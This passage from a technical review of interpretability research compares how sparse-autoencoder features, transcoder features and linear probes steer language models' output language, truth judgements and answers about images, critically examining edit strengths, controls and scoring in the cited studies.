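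The effect of steering depended strongly on the layer, and edits to the early layers of the 42-layer model did very little. For Spanish and French, the texts stayed closest in meaning to their prompts when the edit was at layers 29 to 36. Results varied more for Chinese and Japanese. One attention head in layer 29 contributed most to the language feature in all four languages, although mainly when the input was in the matching language. A component that many languages share may therefore help build features specific to each one. Chou and colleagues measured only how closely the head's output lined up with the features, so confirming its role would require ablating it.

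Al Ghussin and colleagues steered translations into a chosen language and found that success also depends on the choice of autoencoder. The direction of the change might matter too. Chou and colleagues steered only away from English, so their results don't show whether one feature could turn French output into English. I expect steering towards English to be harder, because earlier ablations found weak or scattered English features.

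### Frequent within a language, rare across languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found language features in a different way. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. Its features can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later blocks:

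$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the block at layer $\ell'$. This makes it easier to trace how a feature in layer 2 affects one in layer 11.

Researchers trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. For each feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages. Activity was more evenly spread in the middle layers than in the early and late layers. A model trained without English showed the same pattern.

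A few features in the last layers fired on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their own language. These features are frequent but not widely shared. For example, in a corpus divided equally between five languages, a feature that fires on 80% of French tokens and no others is active on 16% of all tokens, which is a lot for a sparse feature.

To test whether these features control the output language, Harrasse and colleagues set the late features of one language to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the target language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying several strengths. The experiment shows that late language features influence the output language, but Harrasse and colleagues don't report a success rate or an effect size that can be compared with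 that of Chou and colleagues.

It is also unclear how separate the languages' features are. Harrasse and colleagues report that between 77% and 89% of the features specific to one language overlap with those specific to another. But they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it come from that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them, so the definition and the reported overlap can't both be right.

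### Steering with the multilingual features themselves

Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on features from the multilingual middle of the network. They asked their models to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" in all five languages, and in some languages the models repeated "men" instead of answering "women". Where the models failed, a group of features connecting men and women was usually missing or weakly active. In the model trained on 90% English, for example, the group was missing for the Arabic prompt but present for most other languages. Adding it to the residual stream made the model answer correctly in Arabic.

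In the other examples where the model failed, strengthening this group of features while weakening a group that copied "men" from the prompt also produced the right answer. The shared features can therefore steer the output even in a language where the model doesn't activate them enough by itself. However, the researchers assembled the groups by hand and tried strengths from 1 to 30 for one group and from −1 to −30 for the other. The results show that some combination works, but they don't establish that a single shared feature has a large effect at a normal strength.

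The layers with the most multilingual features seem to be those where Arad and colleagues found low scores for both input and output. The two studies used different models and kinds of features, so the correspondence is only suggestive. The middle layers may represent a concept in a form that several languages use, which later layers turn into words. Steering with such a feature could then change the answer without directly promoting the 20 words on its list.

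### Choosing the strength

Steering strength has no natural unit, so comparing two features requires deciding how strongly to steer each. In a 9-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured the strength at which each feature begins to respond. Within the range of strengths tested, 2.7% of features failed to respond at layer 20 and 46% failed at layer 36. These features had already passed a check that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities at least slightly. Many of those that failed might have responded at higher strengths, so the share of features that "can steer" depends partly on the maximum strength tested.

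This result seems to conflict with the finding that late layers are the best place to change the output language. The tasks differ, and so do the rules for setting the strength of an edit. Activations often grow with depth, so an edit of fixed length disturbs a late layer relatively less, while Chou and colleagues' edits grow with the activations. This difference alone could change how the layers rank.

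The same problem arises for features in the same layer. In the invented example below, feature A has a natural strength of 40 and feature B has a natural strength of 10. Each unit of steering raises the share of texts that contain the concept by 1 percentage point for A and 2 for B. Each unit also lowers a coherence rating by 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B.

| What is held equal | Edit to A | Edit to B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
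|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of natural strength (1 ×) | 40 | 10 | 40 points | 20 points |
| Length of the edit | 20 | 20 | 20 points | 40 points |
| Loss of coherence (0.8) | 40 | 20 | 40 points | 40 points |

Feature A is twice as effective by the first rule, half as effective by the second and equally effective by the third. All three results are valid because each rule measures something different. Comparing features at equal multiples of their natural strength shows what they do at levels the model might itself produce. Comparing them at equal vector lengths shows how sensitive later layers are to each direction. Comparing them at equal loss of coherence shows which feature gives more control for the same damage to the text, which is probably what people who want to use steering care about.

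In many studies, researchers instead choose the best strength for each feature. Brinkmann and colleagues did this when steering translations, and Arad and colleagues chose the strength with the best ratio of listed words to perplexity. This is a fair test of what a feature can do at its best, but the edits then differ in size and may do different amounts of damage.

The choice of rule matters especially for shared features, because they tend to be strongly active. In *SharedSAE*, each model represents a token with 128 features, of which all four models select about 59. Those 59 alone account for 72.5% of the variance in the models' activations, nearly as much as the 74.6% accounted for by each model's 59 strongest features. A rule based on natural strength will therefore tend to give shared features larger edits than other features, and some of their apparent advantage could come from the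 size of the edit.

A direct test would steer with shared and unshared features at several strengths, then compare their effects at equal edit lengths and at equal losses of coherence. The dictionary of Ognev and colleagues has few features for the unshared group. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed specific to one model. When the researchers extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, 497 of those features proved to be shared, 593 fired too rarely to classify, and 305 still looked specific to one model.

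## Evidence across datasets and modalities

Shared features tend to be strongly active, so comparing them with other features can confuse the effect of sharing with the effect of strong activity. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed features that fire on nearly every prompt for a given task, and compared this with removing other features that fire about as often and as strongly. Removing the recurring features did far more damage.

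### Features that recur across prompts

Hoang and colleagues studied the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using three autoencoders (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), which differ in how they keep features sparse. Each has a dictionary of about 65,000 features.

The prompts cover four tasks. In the copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and during the repeat the model has to give the word that came next the first time. In the labelling task, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" together, and the model has to spot the triggers among other words. The rule task states rules using invented terms, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the translation task gives a few example translations followed by a new word to translate.

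Each task has 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families of 50. The prompts in a family share the same examples, template or rules. Hoang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation is 100%.

A feature counted as recurring only if it was active at the last token of at least 90% of all prompts. It also had to be active on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families, which excludes features that respond only to particular words. Between 4 and 78 features met both criteria, depending on the task and the autoencoder.

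Some of these features also recur across tasks. With the TopK autoencoder, the copying and labelling sets had an intersection over union of 0.40. The sets contain five and nine features, so they must share four. Overlap was much lower with the ReLU autoencoder, at most 0.13 for any two tasks.

### Controls matched for frequency and strength

Hoang and colleagues set all the recurring features for a task to zero at the last token of the prompt, keeping the autoencoder's error term. They then repeated the ablation with 20 control sets, each containing the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and average strength. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

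| Autoencoder | Task | Features removed | Loss, recurring features | Average loss, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| ReLU | Labelling | 25 | 23.5 | 6.6 |
| ReLU | Rules | 78 | 28.7 | 5.6 |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 34.9 | 4.3 |
| TopK | Labelling | 9 | 81.6 | 6.4 |
| TopK | Rules | 22 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 27.1 | 1.8 |
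| Matryoshka | Copying | 4 | 35.7 | 4.2 |
| Matryoshka | Labelling | 14 | 80.1 | 5.3 |
| Matryoshka | Rules | 20 | 82.1 | 7.9 |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 34.0 | 2.5 |

The recurring features did between 2.5 and 15 times as much damage as the controls. If prevalence and activation strength determined the effect, the two groups would have done about the same damage. Prevalence therefore can't account for the recurring features' effect, even combined with activation strength.

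The features in this ablation were chosen by activity alone, unlike those in several of the earlier group ablations, so the selection rule doesn't guarantee a large effect.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of prevalence. The two groups were matched to have similar prevalence, so comparing them can't show what would happen if prevalence changed and everything else stayed the same. The groups also differ in how they meet the 90% rules, because any feature that met both would be in the recurring set. For example, a feature that fires on every prompt in 850 families and on 70% of the prompts in the other 150 is active on 95.5% of prompts overall but fails the second rule, so it could serve as a control.

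The recurring features may therefore be spread more evenly across the families than the controls are. If so, firing reliably in every kind of prompt could partly distinguish the important features, which would support the idea that sharing matters. Comparing features with the same overall frequency and strength but different spread across families could test this.

It is also unclear how specific the recurring features are to these tasks. A feature that fires at the end of every prompt, whatever the task, would satisfy all the rules. Hoang and colleagues found no overlap with features for recalling which country a city is in, but they chose the city features by a different method, which searches for features needed to change the answer. The recurring features could therefore still be active on questions about cities. Removing them on those questions and measuring the loss of accuracy would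 show whether they matter only for tasks like copying.

As in the stereotype study, the choice of autoencoder made a large difference. On the rule task, removing 78 ReLU features lowered performance by 28.7 points, while removing 20 Matryoshka features at the same layer of the same model lowered it by 82.1. Hoang and colleagues point out that these joint ablations don't show that each feature is necessary.

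### One feature in many prompts

To study features one at a time, Hoang and colleagues removed a single feature in up to 64 prompts and recorded how the logits of all the words in the vocabulary changed. Here they ran the baseline through the autoencoder too. They scaled each change to length one, giving a direction $v_i$ for prompt $i$, and measured how well the directions agree:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i^\top v_k$$

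A score of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions. A score near 0 can mean that the changes in different prompts have little in common, but other patterns can also produce a low score, such as when half the changes point one way and half the opposite way, so that they mostly cancel. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested for opposite directions, several clusters of directions, and changes confined to a few dimensions.

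Of the 239 recurring features selected, counting each task and autoencoder separately, only three had a single consistent direction. Three more had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories. Features for recalling a city's country had effects confined to a few dimensions more often, in 14% to 36% of the cases with enough data, but only 25 of about 10,600 such features had a single consistent direction.

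These results don't necessarily mean that the features do something different in each prompt. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the logit of the correct word by 2 in every prompt and changes nothing else. If the correct word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, the two changes are at right angles and $C$ is 0. But the effect on the logit of the correct answer is the same in both prompts. The measured stability of a shared feature's effect can therefore depend on whether researchers track particular words or the correct answer.

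Hoang and colleagues make a similar point about copying, and conclude that a fixed steering direction may not be enough to control such operations.

### Truth probes that transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed early on that even when a probe transfers well between datasets, intervening on the probe's direction may not change the model's behaviour much. They trained probes in Llama 2 models to tell true from false in simple statements about the locations of cities or the sizes of numbers, then tested the probes on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

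There are several ways to find a truth direction. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates true from false statements. The "mass-mean" method subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. Probes built with the different methods had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements.

To test the directions causally, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement, and asked whether the new statement was true. For false statements, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement. Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, is the same kind of ratio as the score Gidi and colleagues used for verb agreement, but with probabilities instead of logits. A value of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true with the same confidence as true ones.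 The table gives the results for making false statements seem true.

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

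In the 13-billion-parameter model, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements, whichever method produced them, but adding the logistic-regression direction achieved only 7% of the full effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the mass-mean effect from 71% to 26%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the methods had more similar effects, and they were about equally good at making true statements seem false.

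Part of the gap between the methods may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that, according to its own probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages and $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction with length one, this rule gives the edit

$$\theta = \hat{w}\,(\hat{w}^\top \delta)$$

The mass-mean direction is $\delta$ itself, so its edit is the whole difference. For any other probe trained on the same data, the edit is only the part of $\delta$ that lies along that probe's direction. If that direction is at 80 degrees to $\delta$, the edit is 17% as long, which would probably reduce its effect.

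Edit length could also explain why the effect dropped after adding "smaller than" statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for the two kinds of comparison are roughly opposite, so they largely cancel when averaged and leave a short edit. In the larger model, the directions agree and the effect barely changed. But length can't be the only factor, because adding negated city statements increased the effect even though, in the smaller model, the direction separating true from false statements is quite different for cities and negated cities. Repeating the experiment with edits of equal length would show how much of the difference in effect is due to direction.

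*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies why models have truth directions, using a one-layer transformer that learns one. In its training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false, so keeping track of truth helps the model predict later tokens. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This suggests why a model would use a truth direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction a particular probe finds is the one the model uses.

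### Reading an image and changing the answer

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of images, compares reading and steering with edits of equal length. Models that answer questions about images usually have a vision encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, and a language model, which takes these vectors and the question as input. The researchers looked for directions in the visual tokens that represent colours, materials, shapes, activities and object names, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B.

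Their method uses the language model itself to find the directions. They ask a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and calculate how the model's final vector would respond to a small change in the object's average visual token. Averaging over several images gives a matrix $J$. If $w_{\text{yellow}}$ and $w_{\text{pink}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of those two words, the direction for changing yellow into pink is

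$$\delta = J^\top(w_{\text{pink}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$$

Like attribution patching, this method uses gradients. It finds the direction in which an edit of a given length should most increase the logit of "pink" relative to "yellow".

The researchers compared it with three methods that don't use the model's response. One takes the average visual token for each concept, much like the mass-mean method. Another trains a linear probe on labelled images. The third compares visual tokens with the model's input vectors for words, on the assumption that images and text share directions. The researchers tested recognition by using each method to pick one of four colours or one of four object names. They tested steering by editing an object's visual tokens and checking whether the model then gave the intended answer. The results below use 16 images per concept, except for the word vectors, which need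 no images.

| Method | Recognises colour | Steers colour | Recognises name | Steers name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept averages | 49.4% | 19.8% | 84.0% | 21.3% |
| Trained probe | 55.0% | 26.0% | 86.8% | 9.7% |
| Word vectors | 51.7% | 6.8% | 61.4% | 4.7% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 43.8% |

The trained probe recognised names best, better even than the model itself (82.3%), but it steered them less than a quarter as often as Decoder-as-a-Probe. With 256 images per concept, the probe's success rate at steering names fell to 5.0%, while the concept averages' rate rose to 28.0%. This resembles the gap that Marks and Tegmark found, and edit length can't explain it because every method's edit was as long as the object's average visual token. But with the same images, the probe steered colours better than the averages did (57.0% to 39.8%), so neither kind of direction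 is always more effective.

The results for the word vectors are the most relevant to sharing between modalities. An accuracy of 51.7% suggests that visual tokens have something in common with the words for their colours, since guessing among the four colours would be right about a quarter of the time if they were equally common. But adding the difference between two words' vectors to the visual tokens rarely changed the answer. So a direction can be partly shared between text and images and still have little effect when added to the visual tokens.

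Decoder-as-a-Probe has an advantage in the steering test because it uses the model's own sensitivity to choose directions. Its success shows that visual tokens can control the answer, so the other methods' poor results aren't due to the model being unresponsive to edits. It also had fewer side effects. With each method adjusted to succeed 40% of the time on a broad set of attributes, Decoder-as-a-Probe changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe.

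### The same edit with questions in two languages

De Senneville and colleagues also asked the steering questions in Chinese, using the directions they had found with English questions. The vision encoder processes the image independently of the question, so the visual tokens and the edit are the same in both languages. Any difference in results must come from how the language model uses the visual tokens or from how the researchers score the answers.

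| What the edit changes | Steering success, English | Steering success, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Material | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| Shape | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Activity | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| Object name | 43.8% | 11.7% |

Colour, shape and activity edits worked about as well in Chinese as in English, and material edits worked better in Chinese. Object name edits worked only about a quarter as often in Chinese as in English. This 32-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the name edits were tested on 400 objects.

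Success at steering names also fell for concept averages, from 21.3% to 6.8%, and for trained probes, from 9.7% to 1.8%. Neither method uses a question, so the drop cannot be due only to the researchers having found the name directions with an English question. The cause must lie at least partly in how the model answers questions about names in Chinese, or in the scoring. For example, if Chinese has several common words for an object and the list of accepted answers omits some of them, a successful edit could count as a failure.

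The scoring may also have inflated the scores in the other rows. In English, the target had to be the model's top answer out of its whole vocabulary, while the researchers read the Chinese answers from the Chinese words for the four concepts. If the model could choose only among those words, the Chinese test was easier, which would explain why many scores rose. It would also make the fall for object names more striking.

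### Using words to edit images and sounds

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured both how similar a model's representations are across modalities and whether intervening on them changes the output. The paper hypothesizes that models map different kinds of input into a common space in their middle layers, and that this space lies close to the words of the language that dominates the training data, usually English.

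In both vision models tested, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, the hidden states (residual-stream vectors) for an image and its caption were more similar than those for mismatched images and captions. The test used 1,000 captioned images. Two vectors from the same model can have a high cosine similarity whatever they represent, so the average similarity of mismatched pairs was subtracted from each score. If a matching pair scores 0.60 and mismatched pairs average 0.55, only 0.05 reflects shared content. Sounds and their labels, such as "duck quacking", were also more similar than mismatched pairs in SALMONN, a model for audio and text.

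They also showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images, and used the logit lens to find which word in the model's vocabulary was closest to each image patch's hidden state. In some middle layers, that word was the correct colour more than 20% of the time.

Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon an image containing two colours and replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with a vector built from words. To turn red into green, for instance, they used the output vector for "green" minus that for "red". They then asked the model to name both colours. The unedited colour served as a control, because an edit that only made the model more likely to write "green" could change both answers. In SALMONN, they used the names of other animals to make the model identify mammal sounds as non-mammal sounds, and the reverse. They report that English words reliably changed the output in both models.

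These results are compatible with the failure of word vectors in Qwen3-VL-4B, because the models, word vectors and edits differ. De Senneville and colleagues added a vector once, where the visual tokens enter the language model. Wu and colleagues replaced the colour patches' hidden states entirely, at a chosen layer and every layer after it, which leaves much less of the original colour for the model to use.

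Replacing an image's hidden states with a word's vector shows that the model can use the vector in that position, but not that it relies on the same direction when it processes an ordinary red image. Ablating the direction for "red" would test whether it does.

The intervention on arithmetic gives stronger evidence that later computation uses the edited information. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write "3". Wu and colleagues added the difference between its representations of the English words "two" and "three" at the plus sign. They counted a success only if the model wrote "2" and then "+1", which kept the sum correct. An edit that only made "2" more likely would not explain the added "+1". At the best strength, the intervention succeeded in over 90% of 846 cases.

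The arithmetic results also show that similarity isn't a reliable guide to where an intervention will work. An expression in digits and the same expression in English words were most similar in the early and middle layers, then gradually became almost no more similar than mismatched expressions. But Wu and colleagues made their successful edits at layer 25 of Llama 3 and layer 30 of Llama 2, near the end of these 32-layer models. They don't compare success at different layers, so the experiment doesn't show where intervening has the largest effect.

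All of these interventions act on whole hidden states or on directions built from words, not on individual features that an autoencoder finds in both text and images. Neither Wu and colleagues nor de Senneville and colleagues tests whether the concepts with the most similar representations across modalities also have the largest effects. One could measure how close each colour's image patches are to its word and compare this with how much an edit of fixed length changes the answer. Four colours would be too few to show a trend, but de Senneville and colleagues use a dataset with hundreds of attributes.
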